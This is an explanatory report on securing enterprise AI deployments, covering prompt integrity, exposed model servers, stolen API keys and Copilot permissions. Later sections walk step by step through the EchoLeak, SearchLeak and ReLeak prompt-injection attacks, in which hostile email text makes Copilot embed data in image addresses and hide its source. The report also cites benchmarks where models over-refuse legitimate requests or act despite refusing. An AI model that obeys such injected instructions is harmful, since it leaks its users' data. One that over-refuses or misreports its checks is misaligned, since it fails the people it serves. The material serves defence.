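A data theft leaves the firm's own copy of the data correct, but to clean up after a prompt change, the firm has to find out when the change happened, which answers it affected and what work relied on them. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) therefore recommends that incident plans cover whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether past outputs need rechecking.

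CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The sceptical commentary calls this too absolute, because a database can log changes and a version history can reveal them. Many organisations keep neither change logs nor version histories for their prompts, although both are standard engineering practice.

The safest approach is to handle a system prompt like program code. Staff edit it in a repository that keeps every version, a second person approves each change, and only the release process can write to the live prompt. The application's database account can read the prompt but not alter it. With these controls, an injection flaw like Lilli's could still have exposed the prompts, but an attacker could not have rewritten them through the application's account.

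An integrity check adds a second barrier. The release process computes a hash of the approved prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character. The application recomputes the hash whenever it loads the prompt and, if the two hashes differ, raises an alarm and uses the last approved version. The approved hash has to be stored where the application cannot write, or an attacker could replace both the prompt and the hash. The same check can protect the list of tools an agent may use and the cut-off scores of a hiring engine, which someone could otherwise change to manipulate hiring results without altering any CVs.

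A matching hash shows only that the live prompt is the approved one, so this check will not detect a bad prompt that two people approved carelessly.

### Open databases and model servers

Some systems have no access controls. Wharton also describes three databases that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found without passwords or encryption. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services, an appliance repair business. Some recordings were hours long because recording had continued after the call ended. A login would have protected this material, and deleting recordings once nobody needed them would have left less to expose.

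Companies that run a model on their own machines can accidentally expose the model server to outsiders. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default. Changing one setting opens it to the network and, if no firewall blocks access, to the internet. A developer might change that setting just to let a colleague try the model.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SentinelLABS's report *Silent Brothers*. That total is cumulative, and far fewer servers were exposed at any one time. More than a third appeared in only one observation, while about 23,000 that kept reappearing produced most of the activity.

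The count gives little indication of how many of these servers belong to companies. Over half sat on telecom networks of the kind that serve home broadband, and many were probably hobbyists' computers. Just over 48% advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. That figure is worrying, but a model that can call tools may have none connected, so a stranger could not necessarily run company software from all of these servers.

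In the mildest case, strangers run spam or phishing jobs on the company's hardware and the company pays for the electricity. The harm is much greater if the server can also search company files, because an outsider can then ask the model for a summary of the project plan or any passwords mentioned in the code, without needing an exploit.

### Stolen model access

Companies that rent a model from a provider pay for what they use and identify themselves with a key, a string of characters that works much like a password. Anyone who copies the key can run up charges on the account, a practice known as LLMjacking. IBM's podcast episode *LLMjacking* describes a small startup that normally paid $180 a month but ran up $82,000 in two days.

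Thieves can sell stolen access to AI models in an organised market. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign in which criminals scanned for exposed model endpoints, tested which ones worked and sold access to them. Pillar, which sells AI security products, calls it the first publicly documented operation of its kind. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that buyers could get access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. Because access can be resold, even a small company's key is worth stealing, whatever data the company holds.

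Keys also leak from users' machines. In June 2026 The Hacker News' *LLMjacking* page reported at least 15 malicious plugins on the marketplace of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Each posed as an AI coding assistant and could steal the developer's keys to AI services. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its main key on a server and having developers' tools send requests through that server under personal logins. A plugin may still steal a login, but the company can see whose it is and cancel only that one.

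Spending caps limit the loss, although IBM's hosts mention thieves who exceeded them. A cap may fail because the provider totals usage late or because the setting only sends a warning. The customer should find out which kind of cap it has before relying on it.

### The way in through a supplier

A company can lock all of its own endpoints and still be exposed through software it buys. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. The agents entered through other companies' sales, HR and IT software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral says they reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

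Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

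Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good research practice requires. Anthropic also told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both timings could be right if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the route that worked.

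Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the attack was. If Anthropic's account of the failed attempts is accurate, its defences around its own software held up better than those around the products it had bought. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

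Breaches at AI companies' own suppliers have caused similar problems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders reached Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, by guessing its online location. They knew Anthropic's naming patterns from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Attackers had got into Mercor through an open-source tool called LiteLLM. An unpublished address gives little protection once a supplier has leaked the naming pattern behind it. In another case, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that a hacker breached an outside AI platform and then entered the systems of the software company Vercel through an employee's account.

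Security certificates are a weak test of a supplier. Paradox.ai passed audits against two demanding security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, in 2019, the year somebody last used the 123456 account. The company told Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by journalist Brian Krebs, that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Krebs also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

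Failures often occur when the customer and the supplier each assume that the other will handle security, according to an expert quoted in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM's coverage of McHire.

### What to fix, in order

The list starts with security holes that any stranger can exploit. Supplier review comes last because it depends on other companies' answers, but the organisation can send suppliers its questions on the first day.

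1. Put a login on every endpoint, including test systems, documentation and model servers. To check, call each one without credentials from a computer outside the company network. The control has failed if the reply is anything other than a refusal, such as a record, a list of models or a detailed database error. In the logs, the sign is a successful request with no user attached to it. Detailed errors belong in the logs as well, since Lilli's helped the agent work out the database command.

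2. Check permission for each record. Create two test users and have one request the other's record by changing the ID number. If the record comes back, the check is missing. In live use, one account working through hundreds of consecutive numbers is a strong sign that somebody has found the gap. Long random IDs are harder to guess, but they leak through links and logs, so the server still has to check who is asking.

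3. Remove dormant accounts, starting with those that belong to tests, suppliers and former staff. Sort accounts by last login, disable the idle ones, and delete them if nobody complains. A failure shows up as an account that no current employee can explain, or as a login after years of silence. Totals can reveal it too. CodeWall counted 57,000 user accounts on Lilli at a firm of about 43,000 people. Contractors or former staff may explain the difference, but someone should be able to say which.

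4. Move keys out of code and personal devices into a secrets manager, a protected store that releases a key only to approved software. Give each application its own key, so that the company can revoke one in an incident without stopping the rest. Then set a spending limit and test it with a low figure. Theft usually shows in the usage records before it reaches the invoice, as a jump in spending, requests at odd hours or calls to a model the application never uses. The startup in IBM's example normally spent about $6 a day. An alert at $12 would have been due within half a minute, if the thieves spent at a steady rate and the provider reported usage immediately.

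5. Protect system prompts with restricted write access, a version history and an integrity check. To test this, change a prompt directly in a copy of the database, bypassing the release process. If the application uses the altered text and no alarm goes off, the check does not work. In live use, the evidence of tampering is a prompt that matches no approved version. Complaints from users are a poor substitute, because a subtle change produces answers that look normal.

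6. Review suppliers by asking for evidence about the faults above. Useful questions are when the supplier last tested whether one customer could open another's records, how it finds unused accounts, and whether contractors follow the same login rules as staff. Inside the company, list what each connected product can read and remove whatever it doesn't need. Warning signs include a supplier account that still gets in with only a password, a connector reading data unrelated to its job, and a certificate offered in place of an answer. Another is the lack of any way to report a flaw. Carroll and Curry found no security contact at Paradox.ai and had to e-mail people at random. Outsiders were the ones who raised the alarm at McHire, Lilli and Sears, so a company should make sure that such a message reaches someone who can act on it, at its suppliers and on its own website.

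## Limiting what an assistant can read

An assistant can expose secrets even when every login and database around it is secure, because the staff who use it can often open far more files than they need for their work. Most of the public evidence concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software.

### How permissions filter the retrieval

Microsoft says Copilot shows employees only company data they already have permission to view, according to the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026).

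1. An employee signs in and asks a question, such as when the office lease ends.
2. The application searches an index, a prepared catalogue of the company's files that also records who may open each one.
3. It discards every result that this employee could not open directly.
4. It adds passages from the remaining files to the model's input.
5. The model writes an answer from those passages.

The protection comes from step 3, which ordinary software carries out before the model receives anything. The model does not need to withhold information from the employee, because its input contains only material the employee could have opened.

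A company that builds its own assistant can lose this protection by letting the assistant search under one account that can open everything. That makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program that can be led to use its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The company can fix this by sending the employee's identity with every search, so that the file store applies that employee's permissions.

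The permission filter also has to run before the search returns any results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which fetching the best matches first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. In another experiment it cites, access rules inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, provided the permission records were clean. The starting rates differ too much for the two experiments to have measured the same thing, but both support checking permissions first.

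### Oversharing

Oversharing means files are open to far more staff than anyone intended. A permission filter cannot correct this because it applies the existing permissions.

John's article starts from a comedy sketch posted on 1 December 2026. An employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury told John that Zenity, a company he co-founded that sells monitoring for agents, had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access to it. He did not say how many.

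Oversharing usually comes from sites shared with the whole company, public links and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft itself calls it "one of the most common risks" in deploying Copilot.

The files were just as open before Copilot, but finding them took effort. An employee who opened one file a minute, eight hours a day, would need 521 working days to look through 250,000 files. Keyword search was faster, but the employee still had to suspect that a restructuring plan existed and guess what to search for. Bargury says companies' permission systems relied on enough friction to deter curious people. An assistant removes that friction, and it can also show a secret to someone who wasn't looking for one, as in the case of Brenda, who only asked about her goals.

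Many companies switch on an assistant without first reviewing permissions thoroughly. Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with 500 or more employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% had completed a thorough review before deployment, and a third had files shared with "Everyone". Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. An hour is a tight deadline, but a company that needs a day or more to produce the report probably doesn't check it often.

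CoreView, another seller of Microsoft 365 management software, reported that two-thirds of organisations in its own survey had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment. Of those, 73%, or about half of the whole sample, cited the risk of confidential information surfacing. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, describes the respondents as security leaders but gives no sample size.

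Both sponsors sell remedies for the problem they surveyed, and neither survey shows how often an assistant has leaked information. The closest figure comes from Syskit's survey, where 39% of organisations had confirmed a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years, but this includes incidents that didn't involve AI.

### Where to enforce the limit

A company can stop an assistant from using a file at four points.

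| Place | What the company does | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source system | Changes who may open the file | The employee, the assistant and any other tool using the employee's access | Copies saved elsewhere; bad permissions that nobody has found |
| Search index | Removes sites from the assistant's search | The assistant coming across the file | The employee opening it directly; files the employee has already used |
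| Sensitivity label | Tags the file and adds a rule that blocks the assistant | The assistant using the file's contents | Files without a label; titles; text the employee uploads |
| Instruction to the model | Tells the model to refuse | Some improper answers | Whatever the model misjudges |

Correcting permissions in the source system is the slowest of these measures and protects the most. It also limits what an intruder can read with an employee's stolen login, and what the next AI product the company buys can read. Its weakness is that the permissions may not carry over to copies. If someone exports the payroll database to a spreadsheet, the database's limits on who sees which rows are lost. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open.

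Restricting the index is quicker. With Microsoft's Restricted SharePoint Search, an administrator picks which of the company's shared file sites appear in company-wide search and in Copilot. According to Microsoft, staff still get results from sites they visit often, files that colleagues shared directly with them, and files they have viewed, edited or created. If Brenda had once opened the restructuring plan by accident, Copilot could still find it for her. The restriction also keeps Copilot from giving some useful answers, and Microsoft shows users a notice that its search is limited. An administrator can instead hide only the sensitive sites with a narrower setting called Restricted Content Discovery.

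A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) rule blocks software from processing chosen material. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns administrators to check which usage rights a label grants, rather than rely on its name, and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot. Even with the rule in place, citations and file titles can appear, and a title like the one in Brenda's story reveals most of the secret.

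Restrictions based on labels also don't cover unlabelled files. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled sensitive files and e-mails out of answers in Cowork, another of its AI products, with release estimated for January 2027. The control would act on material already classified as sensitive, so it would not exclude a sensitive file that the classification missed.

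A sensible plan is to correct permissions at the source, starting with personnel, legal and acquisition files, and to restrict the index while this is done. Labels are most useful for files that some staff must read but no assistant should process.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not access control

Suppose the system prompt tells an assistant not to discuss salaries with anyone outside HR. If retrieval has already put the salary file into the model's input, the salaries stay confidential only if the model handles every question correctly.

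Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested that kind of judgement. They took Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases, and gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to a few non-sensitive tables. A conventional program worked out which questions each role was allowed to have answered. The researchers then compared three designs:

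- a single model read the access rules and either wrote a database query or refused;
- one model wrote the query and a second model checked it against the rules;
- a model trained on examples of allowed and forbidden requests made the decision alone.

Each design received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system allows forbidden requests or blocks legitimate ones. Adding the checker raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. The best of the trained models, Mistral-7B, scored 0.93 on Spider, the collection its training data came from, but only 0.66 on BIRD.

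Longer access rules made all three designs less reliable. This table gives the share of BIRD queries that each one wrongly allowed.

| Design | Short rules (about 2,700 characters) | Medium (about 8,000) | Long (about 22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Writer and checker | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Trained model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

For the first two designs, these percentages match the paper's precision and recall figures only if they are shares of all queries, including legitimate ones. If so, the writer and checker together let through more than half of the forbidden queries when the rules were long. Smaller models sometimes replied "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway.

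These models were small and are now old. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger models in April and May 2026 on 135 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair differed in a single fact that made one authorised and the other not. When the models had no information about who had authority, they turned down 40% of the unauthorised requests. With a list of the user's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document, they turned down 86%. They completed only 61% to 63% of the authorised requests in either case. Siu, Shi and colleagues conclude that "authorization checks belong in the harness", the software around the model.

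*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) found that newer models still make mistakes. It tested 11 model configurations on 100 office tasks, each in an authorised and an unauthorised version, and a model passed a task only if it handled both versions correctly. GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 59.3%. These rates describe a deliberately hard set of tasks, not everyday office work, because Zhao and Lin based their choice of tasks partly on earlier trials with models.

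In 42 of the tasks, even reading a certain record required permission. Gemini opened such records too early in 81.7% of the unauthorised runs, then refused the forbidden action every time. The protected text was already in its input by then, but a tester who checked only its final action would have found nothing wrong. GPT 6.2 Astra made this mistake much less often, but across the full set of tasks it explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests.

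Zhao and Lin also provide the best evidence in favour of prompts. On 12 separate tasks with protected records, adding a short checklist of what to confirm before acting raised the pass rates of the four models they tested from between 31% and 86% to between 97% and 100%. This is a good reason to write such checklists, but somebody has to foresee each check, and the tests did not include instructions hidden in documents. Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgement as a layer of defence that supplements technical enforcement and does not replace it.

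A prompt rule differs in kind from an access check, however good the model is. A file system takes the employee's identity from the login and gives the same answer regardless of how they phrase the request, but a model may accept an employee's typed claim to be the HR director. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate between the assistant and the document store that never reads the request, so no wording can influence it.

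Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) object in *Contextual Candour* that permissions on whole documents are too coarse. A quarterly report may put revenue trends that an analyst needs beside acquisition plans meant only for executives, and dividing up millions of such documents is impractical. They trained models to adjust the detail of an answer to the reader's role. The models disclosed an appropriate amount in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods. That is a clear improvement but still too unreliable to protect an acquisition plan, so a company can split the few hundred reports that would do the most damage if leaked.

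### The February 2026 Copilot fault

A code error let Microsoft's Copilot Chat process e-mail labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite data loss prevention (DLP) rules that some customers had set to keep such e-mail out of Copilot. John, citing The Register, reports that Copilot could summarise the messages. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an article on a site for Microsoft 365 administrators.

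The messages were in the users' own mailboxes, so the fault did not by itself show anyone a colleague's mail. But it broke a promise that companies had relied on, for example when they told their lawyers that Copilot would not process certain correspondence. The ordinary permissions still worked while the label rule failed, which is another reason not to rely on labels alone.

A simple test would have caught the fault. The writer at Office365ITPros sent a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. The writer's company account already had the fix, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. If anyone had run the same test on a Sent Items folder while the fault was active, Copilot could have summarised the message.

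The test also needs a comparison message, because an assistant may withhold a protected fact only because it failed to find it. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants with memory, found that assistants withheld protected facts mostly because they did not have them, not because they were applying the permission. A fuller version of the test follows.

1. In every folder that holds mail, including Sent Items, Drafts and the archive, place two messages about different invented projects. Label one confidential and leave the other unlabelled.
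2. Ask the assistant about each project.
3. Count a folder as passed only if the assistant describes the unlabelled project and withholds the labelled one. If it describes neither, the search may simply have missed both.
4. Repeat the test every day, since the supplier can change its software at any time. Run it again after any change to the blocking rule.

A test that covered only the inbox would have passed throughout January.

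### A worked clean-up

In this invented example, a purchasing analyst needs 3,000 files but can open 250,000, and Copilot can search all of them. The analyst can open 205,000 of the files only because a group containing every employee has access to dozens of old sites. Another 27,000 are in folders that colleagues shared through company-wide links. The remaining 18,000 belong to the purchasing team or were shared with the analyst by name.

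| Step | Files the analyst can open | Needed files still open | Unneeded files still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 250,000 | 3,000 | 247,000 |
| Remove the company-wide group from the old sites | 45,000 | 2,720 | 42,280 |
| Expire company-wide links more than a year old | 18,000 | 2,600 | 15,400 |
| Restore three folders to the purchasing team | 19,000 | 3,000 | 16,000 |

The first step limits the assistant most, because group membership gives standing access to everything the group can open. *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Office365ITPros, 2024) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a company-wide link makes a file available to an employee's Copilot only after that employee has used the link. The 27,000 files are therefore behind links the analyst has already opened. Expiring the unopened links doesn't reduce that total, but it prevents the analyst from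 adding to it by opening them. In its own deployment, Microsoft enabled company-wide links so that employees would not have to give large groups access.

The two cuts also take away 400 files that the analyst needs. Removing the group accounts for 280 of them, including the travel forms and the approved supplier list. Expiring the links accounts for the other 120, including a tender folder that the analyst opens every January. Some of the damage is hard to notice. A spreadsheet that copies exchange rates from the finance site may keep showing last month's figures without an error message.

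The company can find such cases in advance by checking which files people opened through the group or the links. The records should go back at least 13 months, because a 90-day search in November would miss the January tender. Site owners then need a week or two of warning and a quick way to restore access. They should restore it to the purchasing team, not the company-wide group. In this example, the team needs 400 files but regains access to 1,000, because the company grants access by folder.

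That leaves 16,000 files the analyst does not need, and the total gives little idea of how much harm they could do. If a manager keeps notes on colleagues' pay in the purchasing team's folders, Copilot can still show them to the analyst. Someone with authority to see the results should sign in to a test account with the analyst's permissions, ask Copilot about salaries, redundancies and acquisitions, and trace each answer the analyst should not see back to the file and the permission that allowed it. Staff will keep sharing files after the clean-up, so the company should repeat the count every month. If the analyst's total has jumped from 19,000 to 60,000 by spring, somebody has probably given a large group access again.

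## Stopping hostile text from making an assistant leak data

Correct permissions don't protect the files that an assistant's user is supposed to see. An outsider can put a prompt injection in an e-mail to try to make the assistant send those files out of the company. Security researchers have done this to Microsoft 365 Copilot repeatedly since 2025.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed an attack it named EchoLeak. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim did not have to open the attacker's e-mail or click on anything. Ravia (2025) gives the finders' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match each step of the attack to the safeguard it got past.

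1. The e-mail arrives. Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to catch prompt injections before they reached Copilot's LLM. Aim Labs worded its instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let them through.
2. Retrieval picks it up. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searches the mailbox along with the company's files and puts the attacker's e-mail into the model's input beside internal documents. The permission filter does not help, because the employee is entitled to read both. Aim Labs also made the e-mail long and covered many office topics in it, so that it would match many different questions.
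3. The model follows it. The e-mail tells the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and build it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the e-mail also tells it not to mention the message.
4. The address gets into the answer. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed a less common notation.
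5. The browser loads it. The address is marked as an image, and browsers fetch images automatically. Microsoft had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the page may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. A Microsoft Teams service was on the list, however, and it would fetch any address that someone passed to it.

The stolen text is part of the image's address, so the attacker can get it from the server's log of requested addresses, even if the image doesn't exist.

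Each of these safeguards would have stopped a cruder attack. They failed for unrelated reasons, and Aim Labs could work on them one at a time. Its first version of the attack required the victim to click a link, the next required the victim to accept an invitation to a website, and the last required neither. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

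Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. The requests went through its services, so it is better placed than anyone else to know, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. This is another case of the confused deputy, since the e-mail's sender uses the employee's access. The label is useful because it describes something software could check. A program may not be able to tell whether a polite paragraph is hostile, but it can record that the paragraph came from outside.

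### SearchLeak and ReLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis showed in *SearchLeak* (2026) that hostile text could also arrive in a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot's search page accepted a query in its web address, and Copilot treated any text there as an instruction. A victim who clicked the link therefore started a search of their mailbox without typing anything.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it was being written, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy failed much as it had in EchoLeak, because it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search would fetch an outside address.

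Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored SearchLeak's severity at 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to act, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that no action was needed. Varonis's own description includes a click, so Microsoft is right that the victim has to act. But the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link, of a kind that office staff open all day and link-checking tools are unlikely to block.

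The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each one gets data out. All three begin with an unread e-mail that Copilot retrieves when an employee asks about something else.

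| Attack | Where the hostile text arrives | What the victim does | How the data gets out | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | E-mail | Asks Copilot a work question | Image address, fetched by Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | Clicks the link | Image address, fetched by Bing | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | E-mail | Asks Copilot a work question | Image address, fetched by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
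| ReLeak, files | E-mail | Asks Copilot a work question | Link in a file that Copilot saves, followed by Microsoft's background processing | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | E-mail | Asks Copilot a work question | Python code that Copilot runs | 17 September 2026 |

Most of what changed was how data could leave, because Copilot had gained the ability to save files and run code. The code was supposed to run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment without network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented this network block and that it failed. Microsoft gave the sandbox flaw its top severity rating, "Critical", and fixed it first.

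Two weaknesses recurred. Copilot still could not reliably separate an outsider's text from its user's request, and Microsoft's injection filter stopped none of the ReLeak attacks. Bing also fetched the attacker's address in both SearchLeak and ReLeak, even though Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak in June, before Cato reported ReLeak between 29 July and 20 August. Blocking any one step of SearchLeak would have stopped it, so a fix could have left Bing available to the next attack. Microsoft repaired the image route between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported it.

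Nobody has reported criminals using any of these attacks. ThreatCluster, which collates security news, says there are no such reports for SearchLeak, and Cato says it knows of no customers affected by ReLeak. That is reassuring about these flaws, which Microsoft has fixed without customers having to install anything. It is less reassuring about undisclosed flaws, because an attack can look like normal activity. A company watching its own network during an EchoLeak attack would have seen an employee's browser contact Microsoft Teams, as it does every day.

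### Three conditions for a leak

The five attacks differ in almost every technical detail, but each needed an assistant that could read private data, read text written by an outsider, and send information to that outsider. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025.

This kind of leak requires an assistant that has access to private data, reads text from an outsider, and can send data out of the company. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, because there is then nothing worth stealing, no outsider's instruction to steal it, or no way for the data to leave. The rule is useful because an administrator can apply it to a list of features without having to recognise an attack.

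Each removal costs the user something different.

An assistant without access to private data can still summarise a single incoming e-mail or a public web page, but it cannot compare a customer's complaint with the contract. It must also have no access to the rest of the mailbox, because a hostile message from one sender could otherwise make it leak messages from others.

An assistant that cannot read text from outside the company can still search contracts and internal reports, but it cannot say what a customer wrote last week. To block this text, the company has to exclude outside emails, attachments, calendar invitations and web pages, and any copies staff have saved in shared folders. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added options after EchoLeak to keep outside communications away from Copilot, and that these options make it less useful.

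An assistant with no way to send data out can still read everything and answer in plain text. It cannot load outside images, provide working links to other websites, include private details in web searches, or run code with an internet connection.

Suppose an account manager makes 100 requests to an assistant each month (all figures in this example are invented). Sixty need only internal files, 12 need a single outside message, 20 combine outside messages with other private material, and 8 are web searches that draw on internal files.

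| What the company removes | Requests lost | Requests that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | 88 | 12 |
| Outside text | 40 | 60 |
| Any way out | 8 | 92 |
| Private data or outside text, with the user switching between two modes | 28 | 72 |

Splitting an assistant into two modes works only if nothing carries over between them. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, an attack from August 2026 that planted text in Copilot's lasting memory. Hostile text stored in the mode that reads outside mail could later take effect in the mode that reads contracts. Microsoft has patched CoSnitch, but a company that builds its own assistant has to give each mode a separate memory or use no lasting memory at all.

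Closing the exits takes the least away from users in this example, and probably in most offices, since people mainly want answers they can read. It is also the hardest removal to be sure of, because an exit can be any feature that makes any computer contact an address the model has written. Microsoft had blocked outside links, outside images and network access from code, and researchers got through all three blocks.

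A less strict option is to let the assistant send data out, but first show the user what it would send. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI does this in ChatGPT and several related products. The user sees the exact information that a link would transmit and must confirm it, or the product blocks the request. This keeps more features working, but it interrupts users and relies on them reading the message. Asking users to approve an agent's actions has the same weakness in general.

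The rule covers only leaks by the assistant itself. A hostile e-mail can still make an assistant that cannot send data out give a wrong answer, such as quoting a fraudster's bank details as the supplier's. The assistant can also persuade the employee to leak the data, for instance by asking them to paste a summary into a web form.

### What a filter can and cannot do

Filters are meant to remove the hostile text and leave everything else in place. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's measures, including a detection service called Prompt Shields, system prompts written to resist manipulation, and "spotlighting", which marks untrusted passages so the model can recognise them. A filter is easy to add to an existing assistant, and when it works the user notices nothing.

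The filter sometimes flags legitimate e-mails. If a company receives 50,000 outside e-mails a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.2% of them (both figures are invented), Copilot will ignore 100 legitimate e-mails a day. Making the filter stricter raises that number.

The larger problem is that an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches each attempt with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of 500 attempts is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 99.3%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. For it to stay at 1% over 500 attempts, the filter could miss only about one attempt in 50,000.

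Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be very different. If the attacker sends the same e-mail 500 times to a filter that always treats identical text the same way, either every copy passes or none does, and the chance of success stays at 1%. An attacker who learns from failures may do better than 99.3%. The defender can reduce the chance by blocking a sender after the tenth hostile message. A filter that stops 99% of attacks on average may also miss one style of attack every time. EchoLeak's e-mail passed the classifier because Aim Labs had worked out what triggered the classifier and left it out.

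In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries, according to VentureBeat. If the tries had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight and come very close to 100% long before the 200th. Some of the test situations were probably easy to exploit and others very hard, so repeating the attack helped only in some of them. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the danger in this test, although 78.6% is still high. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-try rate to 57.1%.

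In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attacks. An assistant's connections can matter more than how often somebody attacks it.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish some of these rates, and they vary widely with the test.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
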